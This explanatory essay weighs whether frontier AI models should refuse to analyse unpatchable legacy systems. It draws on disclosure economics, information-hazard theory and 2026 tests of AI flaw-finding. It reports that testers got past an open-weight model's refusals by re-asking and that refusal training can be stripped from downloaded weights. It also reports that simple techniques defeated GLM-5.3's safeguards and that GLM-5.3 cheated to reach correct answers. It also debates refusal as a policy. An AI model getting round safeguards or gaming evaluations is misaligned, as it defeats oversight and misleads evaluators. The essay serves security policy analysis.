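# Should frontier AI models refuse to analyze legacy systems that cannot be patched?

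## What is an unpatchable system, and what is the AI being asked to do?

An unpatchable system is a computer, device or program that is still in use but whose security flaws will never be repaired. Hospitals, factories, railways and households all have some. Frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, can now read the code in these systems and find flaws, and people ask them to do so. The owner of an old system may need that information to protect it, but an attacker can use the same information for as long as the system stays in service. Developers have to decide how their models should respond to these requests, and one option is to refuse.

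### Flaws, exploits and patches

Security engineers use the word "vulnerability" loosely. The *vulnerability* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions, one as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". Most describe a weakness that somebody could exploit. In the narrower sense that matters when an AI model reads code, a vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make the system do what its owner does not permit.

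An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that turns a flaw into an attack. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* notes define it as a tool. The flaw is in the product whether or not anyone knows about it, but someone has to build the exploit. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion made the same distinction in a 2019 notice for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of security flaws. They described a flaw in the chips of older iPhones and used the name "Checkm8" for an exploit that a researcher known as axi0mX had developed for it.

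Turning a flaw into a working attack can take little work or a lot. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a similar flaw in two later Apple chips, the A12 and the A13. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), using the flaw to take control of the A12 was relatively straightforward. The A13 has an extra protection, and taking control of it required a lengthy series of further steps. Along the way, researchers usually produce a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, short of a full attack.

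A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. Owners can also respond to a flaw by accepting the risk, insuring against it, switching the product off, or adding a protection such as a firewall, which security engineers call a compensating control. But as NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) points out, only installing a patch or a newer version removes the flaw without taking away something the product does.

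Manufacturers eventually stop issuing patches for their products. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet for owners of network equipment from CISA, the FBI and Britain's NCSC, calls a device unsupported once its manufacturer has stopped both monitoring it for defects and updating it. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and several of the cases below come from its public warnings.) Here, "end of life" means the point after which the manufacturer issues no more fixes.

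NIST's category of "unpatchable assets" covers any system that its owner cannot easily patch, including a machine that has to run without interruption for a long time. In the stricter sense, an unpatchable system is one in use whose flaws will in practice never go away, because nobody will make a fix or nobody can install one. Plenty of equipment is unpatchable only in NIST's broader sense, so it helps to look at the causes separately.

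### Four ways a system becomes unpatchable

The simplest reason a system cannot be patched is that its maker has gone out of business. Industrial Control Links, an American company, sold small controllers that factories in North and South America use to run equipment. In April 2023 CISA published a warning, *Industrial Control Links ScadaFlex II SCADA Controllers*, about a flaw that lets an attacker remotely overwrite, delete or create files on the device without logging in. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Such notices normally direct owners to a fix, but CISA reported that the company was closing and that continued support might be unavailable.

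A maker can also stay in business but stop supporting a product. The German firm Kieback&Peter makes controllers for buildings, and in 2024 a researcher reported three flaws in them that together could give an outsider full administrator rights. CISA's *Kieback&Peter DDC4000 Series* lists ten affected models. The five newer ones get corrected firmware (the software that runs inside a device). The five older ones have reached end of life and get no fix, only advice to keep them on a separate network and consider replacing them. In a third variation, Siemens currently has no plan to fix a flaw in building devices that are used worldwide, according to CISA's *Siemens BACnet ATEC Devices* (2025).

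If a company has gone out of business, a flaw in its product is effectively permanent unless another firm takes the product over. The Siemens flaw is permanent only because Siemens has decided not to fix it. Siemens could reverse that decision, but an owner would be unwise to count on it.

In other products, the flaw is in hardware that nobody can rewrite. The first code an iPhone runs when it powers on, for example, is fixed in the chip at manufacture, and Apple cannot change it afterwards. The flaw behind checkm8 is in that code, in every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. An attacker needs the phone in hand, connected to a computer. Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution, and wrote that only replacing the phone with one that has a different chip guarantees immunity. The flaw that Paradigm Shift published extends the problem to the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 generations,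 which MacRumors said will stay vulnerable "for the rest of their lives".

A simpler hardware limit, a lack of space for new code, can also make a device unpatchable. CISA's *Environmental Systems Corporation Data Controllers Vulnerabilities (Update B)* reports that, according to the company, one of its data controllers had no code space left for further security patches. Even a willing manufacturer with money to spend could not fix such flaws in units already sold.

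Railway signalling is the standard example of a system that safety certification rules make hard to patch. Engineers design and certify it for several decades of service on the assumption that it will change little, and frequent security updates would violate the certification unless the design allows for them, according to *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (2020). A change that could affect the safety functions needs new approval from the national safety authority, and the analysis for that typically takes months. *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (2020) describes a design that keeps the security functions in separate units, so that staff can update them without reopening the safety approval.

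Hospitals and office buildings have the same problem. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Martin Lee of Cisco's security research group Talos explained that medical equipment and building management systems are often certified for one defined set of software, which the owner cannot easily change. NIST warns that an owner who changes it anyway may void the warranty and lose the manufacturer's future support. Patching a device while it runs could also disrupt its timing. *Patchlings* (2026), which presents a method for safely patching running devices in cars, cites fear of such disruption as a key reason why nobody yet does the same in pacemakers and similar devices.

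Most certified systems can be patched, but slowly, and some may never be patched. If re-approval costs more than the equipment's remaining years are worth, the owner may reasonably leave the flaw in place. An attacker can then exploit it just as if no fix were possible.

The last cause is that a fix exists but cannot be installed on existing devices. In 2020 Mitsubishi Electric disclosed a flaw in a long list of factory controllers that lets an attacker pose as a legitimate machine and issue commands. For many models, the company shipped corrected software in new units, but owners of earlier units cannot install it. Mitsubishi Electric's *Impact of Impersonation Vulnerability in TCP Protocol Stack* (2020) recommends that these owners rely on firewalls and locked cabinets and, in some cases, consider moving to a newer product line. Many models in that line can be fixed with a download. For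 one module, units on firmware versions 9 to 13 can be updated, but units on version 8 or earlier cannot.

For those older units, the flaw is as permanent as one in a phone's chip. Other delivery problems only delay the patch. A factory may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown, test the patch first, or update another program that depends on the flawed one. NIST lists all three among the ordinary reasons for late patching.

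The Mitsubishi and Kieback&Peter cases show that "unpatchable" describes a particular device in a particular place. One owner may be able to fix a flaw with a routine update, while another is permanently stuck with the same flaw in the same code. The code alone may not show which situation applies.

### What "analyze" can mean

An AI model that receives a piece of old code may get any of several requests about it. They form a ladder, and each rung brings the reader closer to an attack:

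1. Explain the code. The model describes what the program does, what messages it accepts and where it keeps its settings.
2. List weak areas. The model names the parts that deserve suspicion, say the part that handles incoming network traffic, without claiming that anything in them is broken.
3. Locate specific flaws. The model points to a place in the code and states what goes wrong there.
4. Confirm that a flaw is real. The model, or a person following its instructions, shows that the mistake has the predicted effect on a running system, usually with a proof of concept.
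5. Write an exploit. The model produces something that works as an attack.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make a similar distinction in their April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They treat finding, verifying and patching a flaw as separate jobs, any of which can be easy or hard regardless of the others. In a big cloud service with thousands of interacting parts, a suspected flaw may be easy to spot in the code but very hard to verify in practice. Flaws in industrial equipment and connected household appliances are easy to find, fairly easy to verify, and hard or impossible to patch. So for the devices at issue here, someone who has located a flaw is not far from confirming it.

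The rungs also overlap. An accurate explanation of how a program checks passwords will reveal a bad check, even if the user asked only for the explanation. At the top, a proof of concept differs so little from an exploit that professionals use the terms interchangeably. CISA began its ScadaFlex warning by saying that public exploits were available, and further down described what it had found as a public proof of concept.

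"Analyze" can refer to any of the first four rungs and, used loosely, might include the fifth. A rule that a model should refuse to analyze unpatchable systems could therefore, if read broadly, stop it from telling a maintenance worker which network services an old controller runs, even though the manual often lists them. Under a narrow reading, the rule might forbid only exploits and leave the model free to locate every flaw in the file.

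Users rarely say which rung they want. "Check this for problems" fits the second, third and fourth about equally well, so the rung depends on how far the model goes. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted Schneier and Raghavan's essay, can find flaws and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance.

### The hospital controller

In a hypothetical case based on real ones, a hospital runs the ventilation on two floors with a building controller. This is an ordinary setting, since NIST classes building management systems as operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment, and CISA lists health care among the sectors that use Kieback&Peter's controllers. The controller's maker has closed, as Industrial Control Links did, so there will be no patch.

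An engineer at the hospital uploads the controller's firmware to a frontier model and asks, "What is wrong with this?" The engineer wants to know the danger before deciding whether to isolate the controller from the rest of the network, filter the traffic that reaches it, or request money to replace it.

A stranger finds the file on an old download site and uploads it to the same model with the same five-word request. The stranger might be a student, a collector of obsolete hardware, an engineer at another hospital that bought the same controller, or someone who wants to know how to turn off a hospital's ventilation.

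The engineer and the stranger send identical requests and identical files. If the model finds a flaw for the stranger, that knowledge remains useful as long as any of these controllers is installed. If it refuses the engineer, the controller keeps running with whatever flaws it has, and the person responsible for it learns nothing. Without other information, the model has to treat both requests the same way. Should it answer, and if so, how far should its analysis go?

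## Why might finding an unfixable flaw do more harm than good?

Suppose the model answers the hospital engineer and finds a flaw that lets anyone on the building's network stop the fans. The controller's maker has closed and cannot write a patch, so in two years the flaw will still work on every one of these controllers that remains in service. If the maker were still in business, the engineer could report the flaw, the maker could patch it, and someone who learned of it two years later could not use it against hospitals that had installed the patch.

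The flaw is in the firmware, so it probably also affects other buildings with the same model. Their owners had no say in the analysis and may never hear of the flaw, yet they carry most of the risk if it gets out. Because only one hospital benefits from the analysis, there is a case for refusing even an entirely honest engineer.

### Why publishing a flaw usually helps

Security researchers routinely publish flaws in ordinary software, and for good reason. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that developers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers could also have found many of these flaws themselves, so publication helps them less than it seems to.

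Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for deciding whether to publish AI research also applies to other knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders. How much defenders gain from publication depends partly on whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Nobody will write a fix for the hospital's controller, and owners of Mitsubishi Electric's older units cannot install the fix that exists. In both cases, publication still informs attackers, but defenders lose its main benefit. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the same point more generally, stating that the harder a flaw is to address, the smaller the benefit of publishing it.

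The closest parallel to legacy systems that cannot be patched comes from locks. Many apartment buildings and hotels have one master key that opens every door, and in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key from an ordinary one. The researcher wrote that nothing simple or completely effective would stop this short of replacing the whole system, which owners around the world would have had to do by hand. The researcher came from computer security, where people expect publication to lead to a repair, but locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

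*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) asks when disclosure makes people safer. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, open disclosure suits software because flaws are hard to keep secret and because programmers who learn of them change the code. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its mines secret because outsiders have little to teach it. An abandoned controller has no programmers left to change its code, so its case is somewhat closer to the army's.

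Some attackers gain more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A capable intelligence agency probably doesn't need a chatbot's help with a twenty-year-old controller, and a vandal with no training could do little with a bare description of a flaw. Ready-made exploit code widens the zone because it takes little skill to run. A model therefore equips more people as its answers move from explaining code toward writing an exploit.

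### Rescorla's inequality

Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* quantified this kind of worry. Rescorla doubted that looking for flaws reduced the harm from attacks at all, even in software whose makers issue fixes.

The argument depends on comparing two ways the same flaw could be discovered. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the maker, who publishes a warning and a patch together. Attackers learn of the flaw from the warning and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch, causing harm C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly, perhaps with a few associates, causing harm C_priv before somebody notices. The warning, the patch and the public attacks then follow as before, so the total harm is C_priv + C_pub.

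Now take a researcher who has just found a flaw and believes nobody else knows of it. Reporting it costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody ever finds the flaw again, and C_priv + C_pub if an attacker does. If p is the chance of rediscovery, meaning that a second party independently finds the flaw, then reporting reduces the expected harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

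Rescorla assumed that every rediscoverer is an attacker, which overstates the harm of staying silent and so favors reporting. In his model, reporting a flaw does less harm than staying silent only if p, the probability that someone else rediscovers it, exceeds C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub), where C_priv is the harm from attacks before public disclosure and C_pub is the harm from attacks after it. The threshold therefore depends only on the relative size of the two harms.

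Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw can be patched, and that secret use would do 20 units of harm (C_priv) and public attacks another 20 (C_pub). Publishing the flaw then reduces expected harm if p, the chance that an attacker would find it anyway, is above 20/40, or 50%. Without a patch for owners to install, public attacks don't die down, so suppose C_pub rises to 180 while C_priv stays at 20. Publishing then reduces expected harm only if p is above 180/200, or 90%.

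The 180 is the least certain of these figures. Rescorla says attacks eventually fall off because owners patch and attackers move on to newer flaws, but he did not know how much each contributes. If attackers mostly lose interest, a missing patch makes less difference, and C_pub might rise only to 30 or 40. Rescorla also noted that owners patch slowly, so many machines stay vulnerable months after a fix comes out. Still, an attacker who specializes in hospitals has good reason to keep using an old flaw that works.

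Delay strengthens the case for silence. Most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now, and economists express this preference as a discount rate. Rescorla assumed that attackers eventually find every flaw, so that p is 100%, after an average wait of about four years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the later harm then counts for 89% of its full size. At 12%, it counts for 66%. In the invented example with a fix, the harm from waiting is 89% of 40, or about 36, far more than the 20 from publishing. Without a fix, the harm from waiting is 89% of 200, or 178, and the harm from publishing is 180, so silence does very slightly less harm even though rediscovery is certain.

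Rescorla's calculation also holds the number of vulnerable machines constant, as he acknowledged in a footnote. For a controller that nobody makes any more, that number can only fall. If a quarter of the units are scrapped during the four-year wait, the harm from waiting drops from 178 to about 134. Silence about a flaw in abandoned equipment therefore allows time for vulnerable machines to go out of use, whereas with supported software it only delays a repair.

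### What the replies change

The inequality depends heavily on p, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw as the researcher, and Rescorla thought p was small. He studied 1,391 flaws in widely used software to see whether finding flaws reduced the number left to find. On the reading most favorable to that idea, half of a product's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no reduction at all. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is small, and publishing does harm whatever the values of C_priv and C_pub.

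Critics disputed this almost at once. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) objected that others are likely to find the same bugs one person finds, citing long experience. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

The most thorough answer came a year later, in Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Ozment objected that Rescorla's database often misdated flaws and left many out, and that nobody could tell how hard people had been looking in any given month. Ozment instead traced 39 flaws in one release of the OpenBSD operating system through its full history of code changes. Two of the statistical models that fitted the data implied that the supply of flaws was running down, with roughly 4 or 11 left, depending on the model. Ozment warned that other models might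 fit as well. A larger study in 2006 also found a decline, though it began later and was slower.

Ozment also looked for rediscovery directly, in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.69%, Ozment confirmed that at least two people had found the flaw independently while Microsoft was still working on the patch. The true figure is probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every repeat finder.

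That is enough to show that p is not negligible, but 7.69% is a long way below 50%, let alone 90%. The figure does cover only a short period, because Microsoft usually needed less than three months for a patch. An unpatchable device may stay in service for decades. If the chance of rediscovery were 8% in each year, to take a round number, it would reach 81% over twenty years. So a long service life works on both sides of the inequality, by making publication more harmful and by making eventual rediscovery more likely. (CyberScoop, a security news site, has reported estimates ranging from under 6% to almost 20%.)

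Ozment's finders were also people who reported flaws to Microsoft, whereas Rescorla's p is about attackers. This difference matters a great deal for supported software. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the value of a report depends on whether attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. If the flaw is in an abandoned controller, neither the first well-meaning finder nor the second has a maker to report it to.

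Ozment suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws, and some fit old devices well. One is that people use the same tools. Another is that there are few places to look if the security-critical part of a product is small, and a building controller is small compared with an operating system. Frontier models probably make both effects stronger, since the hospital engineer and an attacker may well put the same file into the same model. Models also find flaws that people have overlooked for decades, and Rescorla's low estimate of p comes from a time when only people were looking. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reports that three of the twelve had been in OpenSSL, a widely used piece of encryption software, since 1998–2000, despite more than twenty years of expert audits.

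Other critics thought Rescorla had underestimated C_priv, the harm from secret attacks. He expected these attacks to stay small, because few people would know of the flaw and an alert administrator would soon notice them. Birger Tödtmann (2004) replied that one group could release a self-spreading program like the Code Red or Slammer worms before anyone had published the flaw. Arnold Reinhold, whose message Rescorla quoted in the same discussion, feared that the most dangerous attackers, such as organized criminals and hostile governments, were saving up flaws for later. If secret use in the no-fix example did 180 units of harm instead of 20, publication would reduce expected harm at any p above 50%.

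The objection about secret use is stronger for old equipment than it was for the office computers of 2004. Few hospitals are likely to monitor a ventilation controller closely enough to notice an intruder, so secret use could go on for years. The resulting harm (C_priv) could be large, though nobody in the exchange tried to measure it.

Kurt Seifried (2004) argued on the Bugtraq mailing list that attackers have their own reasons to look for flaws and will keep looking, whether or not finding them is a good idea. That is true, but the inequality already allows for it. The answer depends on whether attackers will find this particular flaw, and how soon.

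### A private answer is not a publication

Rescorla's researcher is deciding whether to disclose a flaw publicly, whereas a model's answer goes to one person. Rescorla drew this distinction himself on the mailing list. He wrote that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins, because attackers still have to find it or hear of it from someone. An engineer who gets an answer and keeps it inside the hospital is in nearly the same position, so C_pub does not arise and the 90% threshold has no bearing on whether the model should answer.

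If the stranger with the same file is an attacker, the outcome is worse than the inequality suggests, because the model has found the flaw for them and they can start using it secretly that day. If the flaw later became public as well, the harm could reach the full 200 invented units.

The harm depends on who is asking and on whether the finding leaks. If one asker in a hundred is an attacker, a single answer carries an expected harm of about 2 units from that source, against 180 for publication. That would strongly favor answering a single request, but a model follows the same rule with everybody. If a hundred people ask about the same controller, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is an attacker, and if several hundred ask, it is close to certain. A model that answers everyone therefore ends up causing nearly as much harm as publication, only more slowly. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend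 that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and developers could fairly apply that test to a model's rule.

The extent of this harm depends on how many people ask for an analysis. A popular home router might attract thousands of requests, and an obscure ventilation controller perhaps a handful, mostly from people who own one. The risk of leaks is harder to judge, because an engineer may put the finding in a maintenance ticket, send it to a contractor or attach it to a budget request, and each copy could leak.

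### What the owner can do without a patch

Rescorla's administrator can either install the fix or risk a break-in. The hospital engineer can also isolate the controller or filter its traffic, options the inequality leaves out. If enough owners responded to publication in these ways to cut C_pub from 180 to 90, the threshold would drop from 90% to about 82%. That is still high, mainly because many owners would never hear the news or would not act on it.

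These protections matter much more when the answer is private. In another footnote, Rescorla conceded that finding flaws might be worthwhile if someone can fix them without disclosing them. He doubted that this would work well for software, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. A hospital that moves its controller to a separate network gives attackers no patch to study, so on this point Rescorla's reasoning supports helping the engineer.

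A defender of refusal can answer that the hospital should isolate the controller anyway. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that if many undiscovered flaws remain, organizations do better to invest in fast patching and resilient systems than in searching for them. The controller can't be patched, so the remaining option is resilience. An owner who assumes that an old controller has many flaws can protect it without knowing where they are.

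The case for refusal seems to depend mainly on how much a finding changes what the system's owner does, since that change is the finding's only value. A hospital that has already isolated its controllers may do almost nothing differently. The finding makes a large difference if the hospital will not spend money until someone demonstrates a danger. It also makes a large difference when the protection itself requires knowledge of the flaw, as with a filter that blocks one specific attack.

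### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition covers the ventilation controller case, where the model's correct answer could lead to harm, but not false alarms or invented flaws.

Several of Bostrom's types match rungs of the ladder. Exploit code is a *data hazard* because its specific details are dangerous, like the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. A general description of the weakness may be an *idea hazard*, because a skilled reader can fill in the rest. Pointing to a promising way to do harm, even one that is already public, creates an *attention hazard*. Bostrom reasons that adversaries have countless ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones, so anything that narrows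 the search helps them. A model that declines to write exploits but lists the weak areas of an old controller still saves an attacker some of that work.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because secrecy suggests the information is valuable. If a model analyzed most firmware but refused whenever a product had reached end of life, an attacker would learn little from the refusal, since manufacturers usually announce when support ends. An attacker would learn much more from a model that refused only after finding a serious flaw, because the refusal would reveal that the flaw exists.

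None of this is an argument for refusing. Bostrom catalogued the hazards of information but left open how they weigh against its benefits. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He adds that policies restricting information have historically tended to serve special interests. A manufacturer that has dropped a product would have such an interest, because customers who don't know about a flaw have less reason to demand a fix or a replacement. Rescorla saw no good evidence that embarrassment makes companies produce more secure software. But Ozment cites research by Arora and colleagues which found that immediate publication made companies more likely to issue a patch and quicker to do so. If a flaw remains only because the manufacturer has chosen not to fix it, keeping it secret may make a fix less likely.

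## Would the flaw stay hidden if the model refused?

If a model refuses to examine the hospital's ventilation controller, the flaw stays in the firmware. The refusal protects the buildings that use the controller only if others never find the flaw or find it much later. In Rescorla's inequality, p is the chance of rediscovery. Two studies from 2017 give more recent estimates of p than Ozment's.

### Two estimates from 2017

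*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private stock of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which used flaws that the software's makers did not know about. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the stock, and over the full 14 years about 40%. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public. The study called some flaws "immortal" because they were in code that nobody maintained any more, so no update would ever remove them.

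*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a much higher rate. Of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, 15% to 20% were discovered independently by at least two people within a year. For Android alone, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws with public reports, so a second attacker who found one of the flaws and kept quiet would not appear in their data. That makes 5.7% a low estimate, and the undercount is probably larger for the immortal flaws, since a finder has little reason to report a flaw that nobody will fix. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports about a few famous products whose makers paid rewards for flaws, which drew many people to the same code at the same time.

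Few people used to search old building controllers for flaws. Auditing unfamiliar software took a researcher months and turned up only a handful, so attackers and defenders both focused on well-known products, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs explained in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026). This left obscure controllers fairly safe.

### Ninety hours with Claude

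In November 2026 the security firm Forescout published a test of how far AI has changed this. Its researchers used AI to find 99 flaws in 90 hours, work they estimated would have taken nine months without it (Geller, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, 2026). They searched 10 TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Manufacturers build the same few stacks into industrial equipment, medical devices and much else, so one flaw can affect products from many companies.

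*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that combined Anthropic's Claude models with existing security tools. The researchers wanted to know what generally available AI models could do on a small budget, since attackers could try the same thing. Code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules the researchers had based on records of earlier investigations. AI agents then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the fault, with researchers guiding it where necessary.

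The automated search produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, and 66 of those were new. Just over half of the new flaws were high or critical severity. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. Inspecting the code cost $935, and model costs totaled between $1,200 and $2,300, or at most $35 per new flaw.

The comparison with nine months of human work somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The nine months were spent on manual code analysis in Project Memoria, which investigated 14 stacks in 2020 and 2021, and researchers had already examined seven of the 10 stacks in the new study. The 90 hours and the model bill also exclude the work of building the system. An attacker starting from nothing would first have to write the scanning rules and prepare the test environments.

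Sugue (2026), in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*, reports the result that comes closest to measuring p. The system found 40% of the flaws that people had already discovered in these stacks, a high rate for a single search. If five groups each ran an equally good, independent search, the chance that at least one found a given flaw would be about 92%. Real searches would tend to miss the same flaws, so the true figure would be lower. A stranger might also find less than 40%, because the scanning rules came from earlier investigations and probably steered the system toward familiar kinds of mistake.

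The hospital's engineer has only the compiled firmware, not its source code. Analyzing compiled software cost Forescout roughly six times as much as analyzing source code and took twice as long, according to Sugue, but one person could still afford it.

Some of the results concern equipment much like the hospital's. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON product lines, and other vendors are still investigating. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Some of the affected devices are discontinued and have no vendor left to patch them, according to Pogorelec's headline, so Forescout may have had nobody to tell about some of the other 12.

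An ordinary user with a standard account might not get as far with the same models, because they could run into refusals that Forescout's team did not. Forescout has written about its access to the CVP, a program through which Anthropic verifies security researchers, and expected that access to help its work. Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at the company, also said that AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers", though it greatly compressed their work. The results support this, since about two thirds of the candidates were false alarms or could not be confirmed, and sorting the candidates took most of the 90 hours.

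### Flaws that went unnoticed for decades

The clearest recent case of rediscovery is an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers use for the firmware that starts a computer. In lab tests, Google's researchers used the flaw to get past Secure Boot, a check meant to block unsigned software. A Google system based on its Gemini models found the flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies found it independently.

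Nobody had publicly reported the flaw in 18 years, and then two parties found it within about four months. If Google had kept its finding secret in May, the secret would have lasted until September at the latest. But Google and Anthropic have some of the best models, so the episode is better evidence of what a well-funded government could find than of what an ordinary criminal could.

The EDK II project merged a fix on October 15. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use, because each manufacturer has to release its own update. A server whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates will presumably never get it.

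In October 2026 news came out that Cipher, an autonomous research system from the firm Causal Security, had found four even older flaws in EPICS, control software for particle accelerators and other large experiments. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. Finding them took three hours and 49 minutes, and Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS, according to Krell. A fix exists, but facilities often go years without installing updates, because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments. Forescout's 80 hours of validation suggest that Roland Lindsey of the security firm Finite State was exaggerating when he told The IT Nerd that detecting serious flaws in firmware is "now trivial".

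Claroty, another security company, tested rediscovery directly on industrial controllers. Its researchers had published three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers earlier in 2026. In October, attackers disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets. Danfoss systems were among their targets, though nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in. Claroty then gave an AI agent fairly limited resources to see how quickly and cheaply it could reproduce the three flaws. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) reports that the agent went from firmware to root, meaning full control of the device, in 30 minutes. This is weaker evidence than the EDK II case if any of Claroty's published research reached the agent.

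### What a downloadable model can do

If a developer makes its model refuse, attackers can switch to another. The most important alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once such a model is released, its developer cannot monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Forescout built its November system around Claude, so evidence on open-weight models has to come from other tests.

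Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with frontier models in mid-2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives results on 70 security tasks, including finding flaws and working out what compiled software does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against a whole network, the lag was closer to seven months. Through most of 2025 it had been six to 10 months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found the model's security abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

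Opus 4.6 can find real flaws. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow, built on Opus 4.6 and open-source tools, that found an unreported flaw in widely used media software, with some human help to confirm it. In Forescout's own benchmark from earlier that year, every model completed the basic flaw-finding tasks and half produced working exploits, according to TechInformed. A year before, 55% of the models it tested had failed such tasks and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. The two best models in the newer test were Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

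Refusals barely slowed AISI's testers down. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally declined a task, mostly when asked to take compiled software apart, which is what someone with an old firmware file would need. The testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. AISI adds that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse. Cost is no obstacle either, since GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15 on tasks that both models always solved.

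AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, after training it specifically to find flaws. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then released them under a license that lets anyone use them.

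*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial interest in this contrast, but AISI had much the same experience with earlier open-weight models.

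Benchmark scores may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The testing firm Irregular saw it carry out multistage attacks, but the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it got some of its correct answers by cheating. Even if GLM-5.3 is only as good as Opus 4.6, people can now download a model that finds real flaws in unfamiliar code. The tests do not show how well it would do on an old ventilation controller, but Schneier and Raghavan consider flaws in such devices easy to find.

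### What a refusal still buys

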